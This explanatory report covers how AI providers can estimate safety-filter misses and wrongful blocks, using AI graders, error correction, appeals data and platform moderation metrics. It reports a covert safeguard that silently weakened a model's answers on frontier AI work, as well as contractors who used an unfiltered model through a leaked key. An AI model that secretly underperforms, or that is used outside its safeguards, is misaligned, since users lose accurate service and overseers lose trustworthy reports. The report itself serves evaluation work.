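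Outside tips can expose failures that no internal detector was designed to find. A tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, they had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Incident reporting laws may reveal more such cases.

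A provider can measure how long failures last before anyone notices, even from a few examples. The contractors' access went undetected for weeks, the January test incident for about seven months, and the gap on the feedback platforms for eleven months. An average of such delays would probably be too low because it leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet.

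## How far can the reviewers who label the samples be trusted?

Flag samples, random audits and second detectors all rely on graders to judge conversations, and the estimates so far have mostly assumed that graders judge correctly. When harm is rare, even a grader that is almost always right can report far more misses than exist.

### A good grader and a bad estimate

Suppose an AI grader reads all 9,989,100 unflagged conversations in the example. It recognizes 90% of harmful conversations and mislabels only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will find 90 of the 100 harmful conversations the filter missed, but it will also label about 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. A provider that treated all these labels as correct would estimate the filter's recall at 8% instead of 90%.

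The same grader does well on the 10,900 flagged conversations. It identifies 810 of the 900 harmful ones and mislabels about ten harmless ones as harmful, which gives an estimate of 7.5% for the filter's precision, close to the true 8.3%. The grader's errors distort the results less here than in unflagged traffic, again because of the base rate. Flagged traffic has about 11 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while unflagged traffic has about 100,000.

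Dobi and colleagues derive a general rule for this. If a grader recognizes a share *r* of harmful cases and wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless ones, and the true prevalence is *θ*, then

relative error ≈ *f*/*θ* − (1 − *r* + *f*)

Missed harm enters through the second term, which can lower the estimate by at most about 100%. False positives enter through the first term, which can inflate the estimate by an ever larger percentage as harm gets rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the grader in the example would overstate harm by 90%, and in unflagged traffic it overstates harm about a hundredfold. Pinterest therefore tunes its AI labeler mainly to avoid false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

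### Correcting for known error rates

If the provider knows how often its grader errs, it can try to subtract the errors. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the grader's own recall, here 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations it correctly clears, here 99.9%. The numerator removes the expected false finds, and the denominator scales the result up to allow for harm the grader overlooks. The formula turns the measured 0.1009% into 0.001%, or 100 misses, when both values are right, but small errors in them can make the estimate badly wrong.

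| Assumed specificity | Estimated misses |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | about 1,210 |
| 99.9% (the true value) | 100 |
| 99.899% | about −10 |
| 99.89% | about −1,010 |

The estimate turns negative whenever the measured prevalence is below the assumed rate of false finds, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviews of the same scientific paper overlap. A provider that did this in the example would report perfect recall. Replacing negative results with zero also raises the average estimate. In simulated antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this was the main reason the formula overestimated prevalence when infections were rare and the test's specificity was 95% or lower.

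More expert checking doesn't really solve the problem. Experts would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, and even then the corrected estimate could fall anywhere between the first and last rows of the table. If they read that many random unflagged conversations, they would find about four real misses themselves. Those four alone would put recall between about 77% and 97%, so the provider would do better to ignore the AI grader.

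Specificity also depends on the material being labeled. Experts at Pinterest typically find that the posts their labeler wrongly flags are borderline rather than plainly harmless. A grader would therefore probably make more mistakes on conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold than on ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's error rates on a random part of the audit sample, with the same weights.

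Low sensitivity causes a different problem. If an AI judge that misses most failures reports none, the formula has nothing to scale up, and only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

### Checking every positive

A simpler remedy is to have experts review everything the AI grader marks as harmful. In the example, that means about 10,080 conversations, or 336 hours of reading at two minutes each, compared with 333,000 hours for all unflagged traffic. If the experts make no mistakes, they will confirm 90 real misses. The grader overlooked another ten, so 90 is a lower bound on the number of misses, and the provider can say that recall is at most 91%.

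The second review has to be strict because the false finds are the harmless conversations that look most like harmful ones. If the experts wrongly confirmed 1% of them, they would add 100 false misses to the 90 real ones. Two experts could judge each case separately, or each reviewer could be required to identify the passage that breaks the policy. Pinterest uses a limited form of second review. When its measured prevalence jumps, it relabels the same sample and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts.

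### Combining many AI labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses AI labels without assuming they are right. An AI grader labels all the conversations, and experts label a random sample of them. The sample gives an unbiased estimate by itself, and the AI labels help correct for an unlucky draw:

estimate = expert share + *λ* × (AI share overall − AI share in the sample)

The expert share is the fraction of the sample that experts judge harmful, and the AI shares are the fractions that the AI grader marks as harmful. *λ* sets how much weight the AI labels get. When *λ* is zero, the estimate uses only the expert labels.

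Suppose experts judged the earlier sample of 500 flagged conversations and found 41 of them, or 8.2%, harmful. This time the AI grader is less accurate. It marks 37 of those 41 as harmful, plus 19 that the experts judged harmless, for a total of 56, or 11.2% of the sample. Across all flagged conversations it marks 11.4%, so the sample seems to contain slightly less harm than flagged conversations as a whole. With *λ* at its best value, about 0.65, the estimated share of harmful conversations rises to 8.3%, and the margin of error falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6. Experts alone would have to read more than 1,100 conversations to get a margin that small.

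According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the result remains unbiased for any fixed *λ* even if the AI labels are biased. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose *λ* from the data and finds the result essentially never worse than using expert labels alone. Using AI labels without any expert sample is much riskier. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tried that on several real tasks, and the confidence interval missed the true value every time.

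Prediction-powered inference helps very little with misses, though. In unflagged traffic, only about one in 110 of the first grader's positives is real, so its labels are almost no help in estimating how much harm the expert sample happened to contain. With the best *λ*, they would reduce the number of expert labels needed by less than 1%. The method is therefore suited to estimating precision, but experts have to check the first grader's positives to find misses.

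### OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI published several estimates of signs of serious mental distress among ChatGPT users, including one for psychosis and mania. These estimates measure use of the model rather than a filter's misses, but the events are about as rare as those misses.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
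| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.

Small labeling errors could account for much of these figures. If OpenAI's system wrongly marked one harmless message in 10,000, false positives alone would produce the whole 0.01% of messages reported for psychosis and mania. The figure for users is even more sensitive to such errors if one marked message is enough to count a person. At an error rate of one in 100,000, false positives would make up only a tenth of the 0.01%. But among people who sent 50 messages that week, 0.05% would have at least one message wrongly marked, which is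 most of the 0.07% reported for users. OpenAI gave no such error rates. It did acknowledge that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, and it called the numbers its current best estimates.

More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, and some of them rated over 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers. These raters agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether the answer was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, so their agreement doesn't validate the estimates in the table.

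OpenAI has since published two updates, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). Neither revises the shares, although the first puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. OpenAI now works with more than 260 mental health experts.

### What agreement between graders shows

Agreement of 71% to 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

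*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If OpenAI's clinicians rated half the answers as undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and their kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all labels are the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one AI judge matched the others on about 85% of safety labels for a category called operational misuse, but its kappa was 0.02, meaning the agreement was barely better than chance. Labels for ordinary traffic are even more lopsided. Two graders that each flagged a random 0.1% of conversations would agree on 99.8% of all conversations.

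On some safety labels, AI graders agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI models, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its AI judge and human annotators, against 0.76 among the annotators. Other results are weaker or more mixed. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found that an AI model's severity ratings of counselling dialogues agreed with human judgments 78% to 87% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39.

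*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on answers to users with signs of psychosis, and found kappas between 0.56 and 0.75. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single judge. Its kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, so an average can hide a kind of harm that the grader judges poorly.

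Human labels contain errors too. On two of Pinterest's policies, a majority vote of three trained reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three AI labels came within two points of the single reviewer. The recall of individual AI models ranged from 14 points below that reviewer's to eight points above.

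None of these studies can show whether a grader is accurate enough to count misses, because they use small sets with plenty of harmful cases, such as the 100 dialogues in *MHSafeEval*. A grader could label 100 harmless conversations correctly and still wrongly mark 3% of harmless conversations overall as harmful, which is 30 times the error rate that ruined the estimate in the example.

AI graders may be more reliable for identifying trends than for labeling individual samples. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of AI safety graders, but the graders' averages over many samples mostly showed the same trends.

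### When the grader and the filter make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. Suppose instead that the grader recognizes 95% of the harmful conversations that the filter flagged but only 20% of those it missed. After experts remove the conversations that the grader wrongly labeled harmful, the provider counts 855 flagged harmful conversations and 20 missed ones, and calculates a recall of 98% when the true figure is 90%. Correcting for the grader's overall sensitivity of 87.5% doesn't help, because it increases both counts by the same factor.

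Shared mistakes also hide wrongful blocks, which makes the filter look better than it is. If the grader wrongly confirms 30% of the example's 10,000 wrongful blocks, precision appears to be 35% instead of 8%, and the false positive rate appears to be 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

The risk is greatest when the filter and the grader are related. The second stage of Anthropic's cascade is a retrained Claude model, so a Claude grader would come from the same family. The company's traffic evaluations for Fable 5.1 relied on an AI model's labels. *RADAR* (2025) describes a related bias, in which an evaluator is less likely to label an answer unsafe if a model from its own family wrote it.

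Choosing a grader from another company only partly avoids shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family. A large model grading a small filter from its own family may overrate it in the same way.

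Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. Judges built on GPT, Claude and Grok were right 91% to 93% of the time. However, they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a set of safety comparisons, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, while the judges individually averaged 71%.

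This weakens the case for using a second AI grader for the stricter review. If two graders each wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless conversations and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about ten false finds in the example. With a correlation of 0.56, they would agree on about 5,600. Nobody knows whether the correlation would be that high for errors this rare, but the provider can't assume it is zero.

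Combining less similar graders can help. Hossain and colleagues found that the six leading models they tested shared few errors with small open models, and a vote that combined both groups was right on 71% of the safety comparisons. But graders with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

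A filter and a grader that use the same policy text can make the same errors, even if the two systems are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the policy lists dangerous chemicals by name and omits one. The filter lets through a request about that chemical, and the grader clears it. An expert who judges by the list would clear it too. Some experts should therefore judge the danger without the list and report where they disagree with it, though these disagreements are harder to interpret where the policy itself is disputed. Giving the grader a different policy may not be enough, since *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes AI judges as having rigid priors about what is safe.

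Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both recommend checking AI judges against cases with trusted labels. Here, those cases must include harmful conversations that the filter missed, such as the 70 supplied by the second detector in the earlier example. If a grader unrelated to that detector recognizes 35 of them, its sensitivity to the filter's misses is about 50%, and the provider can estimate the total by doubling the number of confirmed misses the grader finds. As with two detectors, shared blind spots would probably still make this estimate too low.

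## What do complaints and appeals reveal?

Complaints and appeals can reveal wrongful blocks that a grader wouldn't recognize, such as when a penetration tester had the system owner's permission, because users know the purpose of a conversation and graders see only its text. But most people who could complain never do, and those who do aren't typical of everyone the filter blocks.

### What has to happen before a user complains

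To complain, a user has to notice the block, know where to report it and think a report is worth the effort. If 60% of the wrongly blocked users in the example notice, 20% of those know where to report it, and one in six of those thinks it is worth the effort, only 2% of all wrongly blocked users complain (0.6 × 0.2 × 1/6). A provider can change any of these shares without changing the filter.

Whether users notice a fallback depends on the product. Anthropic shows a notice in its own apps, but users of products built on its API see only what the developer chooses to show. Someone who leaves an agent running for hours may never check for a notice.

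The available routes also affect which errors people report. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, asks for feedback from users whose blocked request seems unrelated to the filtered topics and from people whose legitimate security work keeps triggering fallbacks. It instead directs life scientists to a verification programme that only organizations can apply to. When the filter wrongly blocks a virologist, the error may therefore lead to an application from their university rather than a complaint, or may leave no record if they work independently.

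The effort of complaining deters people most when the harm is small. A fallback still gives the user an answer, often a good one, so a provider that replaced refusals with fallbacks would probably get fewer complaints even if its filter made as many mistakes. Drug regulators have the same problem with mild side effects, which patients seldom report.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose each of the 10,000 wrongful blocks in the example affects a different user, and all of these users can appeal. If 2% of them do, reviewers get 200 appeals. Assume that they reverse 150 of these decisions and that no one the filter flagged correctly appeals.

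| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 200 of 10,900 flags | 1.8% |
| Overturn rate | 150 of 200 appeals | 75% |
| Overturned decisions as a share of all flags | 150 of 10,900 flags | 1.4% |
| Flags that were actually wrong | 10,000 of 10,900 flags | 92% |

A provider could truthfully announce that it had reversed only 1.4% of its blocks, and many readers would mistake this for the error rate, which is about 67 times as high.

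If reviewers reverse only blocks that were really wrong, the number of overturned decisions is a lower bound on the number of wrongful blocks. The filter therefore made at least 150 wrongful blocks, and its precision is at most 98.6%. This bound is useful against a provider that denies making mistakes, but it is very weak.

The overturn rate covers only the decisions that people appealed, so it depends on who appeals. If 100 of the 900 rightly flagged users also appealed and lost, the rate would fall from 75% to 50% with no change in the filter or the reviewers. The rate also depends on the reviewers, who rejected 50 valid appeals in this example. A low overturn rate can mean that the filter is accurate, that many rightly flagged users appeal, or that reviewers tend to confirm the original decision.

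The appeal rate doesn't measure error, but it can help a provider compare one month with the next if the notice, the appeal form and the consequences of a block stay the same. Even then, a fall may mean that users have given up on appealing.

To get from appeals to the number of wrongful blocks, the provider needs two more quantities:

wrongful blocks = overturned decisions / (*a* × *s*)

Here *a* is the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal, and *s* is the share of valid appeals that reviewers grant. In the example this gives 150 / (0.02 × 0.75) = 10,000. If 10% of wrongly blocked users had appealed instead of 2%, the same 150 reversals would imply only 2,000 wrongful blocks. Appeal records alone are not enough to estimate *a*, because they omit the wrongly blocked users who never appealed.

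### Anthropic's figures on account bans

Anthropic publishes appeal figures for account bans. *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the company's figures for the second half of 2025. For a single blocked request, Anthropic's help page offers a feedback button rather than an appeal.

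| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals, equal to 5.1% of the bans. So even when people lose their whole account, only about one in 20 to one in 30 appeals.

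The 2026 figures imply at least 42,000 wrongful bans in six months, assuming that reviewers reversed only mistakes. If banned users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could still exceed 1.2 million, because reviewers may have rejected valid appeals and some innocent users may have opened a new account instead of appealing.

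The overturn rate tripled between the last two periods in the table, while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have become less careful about whom it bans, or more generous on appeal. It may also be counting different kinds of bans. In 2025 the company described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which lists harmful and forbidden uses. The 2026 page also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

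Age checks could have a similar effect. Anthropic disables accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18, then lets the user prove their age through an outside company. It doesn't say whether it counts adults' reinstatements through this process as successful appeals. If 16% of the 2026 appeals were of a new kind that succeeded half the time, the overall overturn rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6%, even if the rate for every other kind of ban stayed the same.

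The rates are also less reliable because reviewers may decide an appeal months after the ban. When bans are rising this fast, dividing one period's reversals by the same period's bans probably understates the share of those bans that Anthropic will eventually reverse.

None of this gives an error rate for the biology or cybersecurity filters. Anthropic publishes a single total for all bans, and most wrongly flagged requests lead to a fallback, not a ban. The figures would be much more useful if the company separated them by reason and by the system that first detected the problem.

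### Who appeals, and which cases nobody examines

People appeal when they have something to lose, know the rules and can explain themselves in writing. A company whose product has stopped working will usually persist longer than a student with a homework question. No AI Lockout argues that public pressure can sometimes make a platform reconsider, while ordinary users have only "a form and silence". If a platform restores an account because of a viral post, the reversal may not appear in its appeal figures.

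The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain about moderation decisions and to take disputes to a certified out-of-court body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The law mainly concerns content that users publish, so it fits private conversations with an AI model poorly. Anthropic reports under it only for certain features of Claude.ai, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes blocking the web addresses of illegal material in search results and acting against accounts that break the rules.

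An out-of-court body may rule for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed material. These default rulings reflect how well the platform cooperates with the body rather than how accurately it moderates. Suppose a body closes 1,000 cases. It examines the material in 500 of them and finds 200 errors, then decides the other 500 for the user by default. The platform has lost 70% of the cases, but the error rate among the cases examined is 40%.

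Complaints about filters could also be decided by default. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it. A reviewer who receives a complaint after that may have nothing to read unless the user saved the conversation. Rejecting all such complaints would lower the overturn rate, and granting them all would raise it, so a provider should report them separately.

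### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Complaints don't reveal errors that users can't see. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

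Fable 5 switched openly to a weaker model for biology and cybersecurity requests, but for frontier AI development it kept answering, only less well. The original system card, which Willison quotes, lists three possible methods for this: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it answers (steering vectors), and making small changes to its weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model, but the card ruled that out, so a user couldn't have discovered the safeguard by checking which model had answered.

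In the example, Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic amounts to 3,000 of the 10 million conversations. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, an essay reposted as *Claude Fable 5 silently degrades its own performance on frontier AI work*, mkotlikov points out that the estimate covers every request that triggers the safeguard and doesn't show how many do so by mistake. The provider would receive no complaint that identified the cause, whether 30 or 2,900 of the 3,000 conversations involved honest users with unrelated requests, because a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer will blame the difficulty of the problem or a badly written prompt.

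*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protest began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use the model for the same work. These critics had read about the safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document. None of the people Goldman quotes reported noticing it in an answer. Without that paragraph, there would probably have been no protest, however many honest users the safeguard affected.

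Anthropic reversed the policy the next day, apologised, and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

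That reasoning is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check the result. The reasoning also implies that the change probably increased wrongful blocks while making them visible, and Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters. The 0.03% estimate therefore applies only to the hidden version, and the revised card gives no share of traffic for the visible one. Complaints can't show which version made more mistakes either, because they would have risen from almost nothing even if the visible version had made half as many.

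Users who are told about a hidden safeguard but not shown when it fires may start to suspect it everywhere. Suppose 2% of Fable 5's ordinary answers were disappointing, and the safeguard spoiled another 0.03%. Only about one disappointing answer in 68 would then be due to the safeguard, but a frustrated user could blame it for any of them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier filters had so many false positives that people were right to expect a wider effect than the company stated. That is a reasonable starting guess, but user reports couldn't have confirmed or refuted it.

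### Complaints about the visible filters

Fable 5's visible filters drew many complaints, some detailed enough to be useful. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how its writer asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the release and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, wrote that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

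A single case like the protein question shows that the filter sometimes flagged elementary biology. It also fits Anthropic's announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. The later normal answer is harder to interpret because Anthropic may have changed the filter in the meantime, or the filter may have given inconsistent results on the same question.

Such cases can't show how often the filter makes mistakes. If one in 500 of the wrongly blocked users in the example posted about it, there would be 20 posts. A service with ten times the traffic and a tenth of the error rate would also produce 20. The number of posts also grows with the size of the audience, since people share an absurd example more readily when they expect others to enjoy it.

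Good experiences are just as uninformative. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, reports that the reviewer had hardly run into the filters. If the filters triggered in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic reported at launch, someone with 20 sessions would still have a 36% chance of never seeing a fallback.

Anecdotes are most useful for deciding where to measure. After the protein question, for example, a provider could draw a random sample of conversations about elementary biology and find out what share the filter flagged.

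The mix of complaints also changes when the filter changes. Constantin reports that the August update, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Students greatly outnumber virologists, so complaints about biology could almost disappear while the filter kept blocking most of what virologists asked.

### Why misses produce so few reports

When a filter misses something harmful, the user has no reason to complain, so any report has to come from someone else, usually a victim or bystander. Anthropic accepts reports of safety issues and jailbreaks by email, and its staff watch public forums for new patterns of abuse. The company also pays an outside firm to search public sources and send alerts.

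These channels work best for harm that other people can see. The victim of a fraud may still have the message that deceived them, and someone who boasts online about a jailbreak leaves a public record. But a victim has to realise that an AI model was involved, work out which provider runs it, and report the fraud to that provider. Suppose 40 of the example's 100 misses led to fraud. If 30% of the victims noticed the fraud, 10% of those traced it to the right provider and half of those reported it, the provider would expect 0.6 reports.

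The other 60 misses might be questions about weapons or malware from people working alone. There is no victim until someone carries out an attack, and even then investigators may never learn that the attacker used a model. A lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that the filter catches such requests, even though the strictest filters exist to prevent these harms.

Delays make harmful requests harder to investigate. A company may discover an intrusion months after the attacker planned it, and a provider that keeps conversations for only 30 days will usually have deleted the relevant one by then. The provider could still learn that its model had probably helped the attacker, but not why the filter missed the request.

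### Making complaints usable

The easiest improvement is to add a report button to the notice users see when the filter blocks something. One click could record the conversation, its topic, the filter's version and the action it took. Users wouldn't have to find a form or describe what happened, and the provider could link each complaint to an entry in its log. Attackers would press the button too, so the provider should treat each report as a case to examine and avoid replying with details about what triggered the filter.

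More reports wouldn't make the sample representative unless the provider chose the users itself. Suppose it randomly picks 1,000 users from the 10,900 flagged conversations and invites them to a review, and 400 accept. They explain what they were doing and provide evidence where they can, such as a contract for a penetration test. Reviewers conclude that 370 of the blocks were wrong.

The share of the 1,000 blocks that were wrong would be 37% if every user who ignored the invitation had been rightly blocked, and 97% if every one had been wrongly blocked. Sampling error would widen this range by a few points at each end. Even the lower end is far above the 1.4% that appeals alone would show. Graders could narrow the range by reading the other 600 conversations in the log. They would also learn about users' purposes from the replies, though people with something to hide have a reason to lie.

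The provider can use the same random sample to estimate how many wrongly blocked users don't appeal. The sample would contain about 917 wrongly blocked users, and the provider could count how many had already appealed without an invitation. If 2% had, that would be about 18 people. With so few, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3%, but repeating the count with new samples would narrow the range. The provider could then use the number of successful appeals to track wrongful blocks between audits, as long as it measured the appeal rate again whenever it changed the notice or the form.

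For appeals, reviewers should also examine a random sample of uncontested decisions, without knowing which decisions users had appealed. If they would reverse 75% of the contested decisions and 90% of the uncontested ones, the provider's overturn rate understates its error rate.

Internal sampling is most necessary for safeguards that have to stay hidden, because users won't complain about a safeguard they don't know exists. The provider could log each time the safeguard is triggered, have graders check a random selection, and tell wrongly affected users afterwards. A form for reporting harmful content that safeguards missed should be open to people without an account and accept pasted messages or screenshots, since a scam victim may never have used the model that wrote the message.

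## How do online platforms measure moderation errors?

For years, Facebook and YouTube have published estimates of what their moderation misses, and European law now requires the largest platforms to report error rates. AI providers could borrow much of this work, but the platforms designed their measures for public posts, and some of those measures don't make sense for private conversations.

### Sampling what people see

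Meta's main measure, which it calls prevalence, is the share of all views on Facebook or Instagram that go to rule-breaking content. Unlike prevalence in the example, it excludes content that Meta removed before anyone saw it, so it is closer to a measure of misses.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to violating posts. Meta draws a random sample of views, and reviewers decide whether each post viewed should have been on the site. If 85 of 100,000 sampled views went to violating posts, the estimate would be 0.085%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.067% to 0.103%. A violating post counts whether Meta never noticed it, noticed it but wrongly left it up, or removed it only after the view.

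Meta samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. Sampling views makes sense for public posts, which do harm by being seen. Suppose one violating post would get a million views and 999 others would get one view each. A moderation system that removed only the 999 would catch 99.9% of the violating posts but prevent only 0.1% of the harmful views.

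YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports a rate of 0.63% to 0.72% of views in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. A simple random sample would need about 130,000 views to produce the 2017 range and at least 300,000 to produce the 2024 range. Platforms can use smaller samples if they sample risky content more heavily, and Dobi and colleagues note that Meta released code for this in 2017.

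The rate excludes spam and livestreams. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says the ranges don't allow for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers marked one harmless video in 5,000 as a violation, they would add 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, more than the width of the 2024 range. The rate also depends on the rules. It rose slightly in 2025 after YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

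Low rates like these don't imply high recall. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* recounts that, according to internal documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed this and pointed to the low prevalence of hate speech on its platform, but both figures can be true if hate speech is a tiny share of what people see. The provider in the example could switch off its filter and still report that only 0.01% of conversations were harmful, about an eighth of YouTube's rate.

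Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, the rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) concedes that it doesn't show what the company is missing. The rate would be even less useful for an AI filter. Hardly anyone reports a miss in a private chat, so it would be close to 100% however much the filter missed.

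Weighting by views doesn't suit private chats. Each conversation has one reader, so every conversation would get the same weight. If each message counted as a view, longer conversations would get more weight just because they have more messages.

On Facebook, the harm often falls on the people who see a post, so counting views helps measure it. When an AI model helps someone with a weapon, the number of people hurt depends on what that person does next. A conversation that produces a scam message for 50,000 recipients still has only one view. Severity would be a better weight than views in such cases. In conversations about suicide, however, the user is the person at risk, so it makes sense to count the users affected.

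### Meta's enforcement precision

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate left out action against large spam attacks. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. It would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations but rely more on user reports for lesser ones. It also raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing a post.

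Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Neither figure shows by itself that decisions became more accurate, because a company can also make fewer mistakes by removing less. If Meta had made 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals, it could have halved them by removing only 500 items with the same accuracy. Meta did remove less in a range of policy areas, which probably explains part of the fall.

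Enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers recheck a sample of removed content. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers most enforcement actions.

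Overall precision mainly reflects the type of content a company removes most. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If 92% of 300 million spam removals and 60% of eight million violence removals were correct, overall precision would still be 91%. For this reason, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes estimating the number of wrongful removals separately for each type of harm and then adding the estimates.

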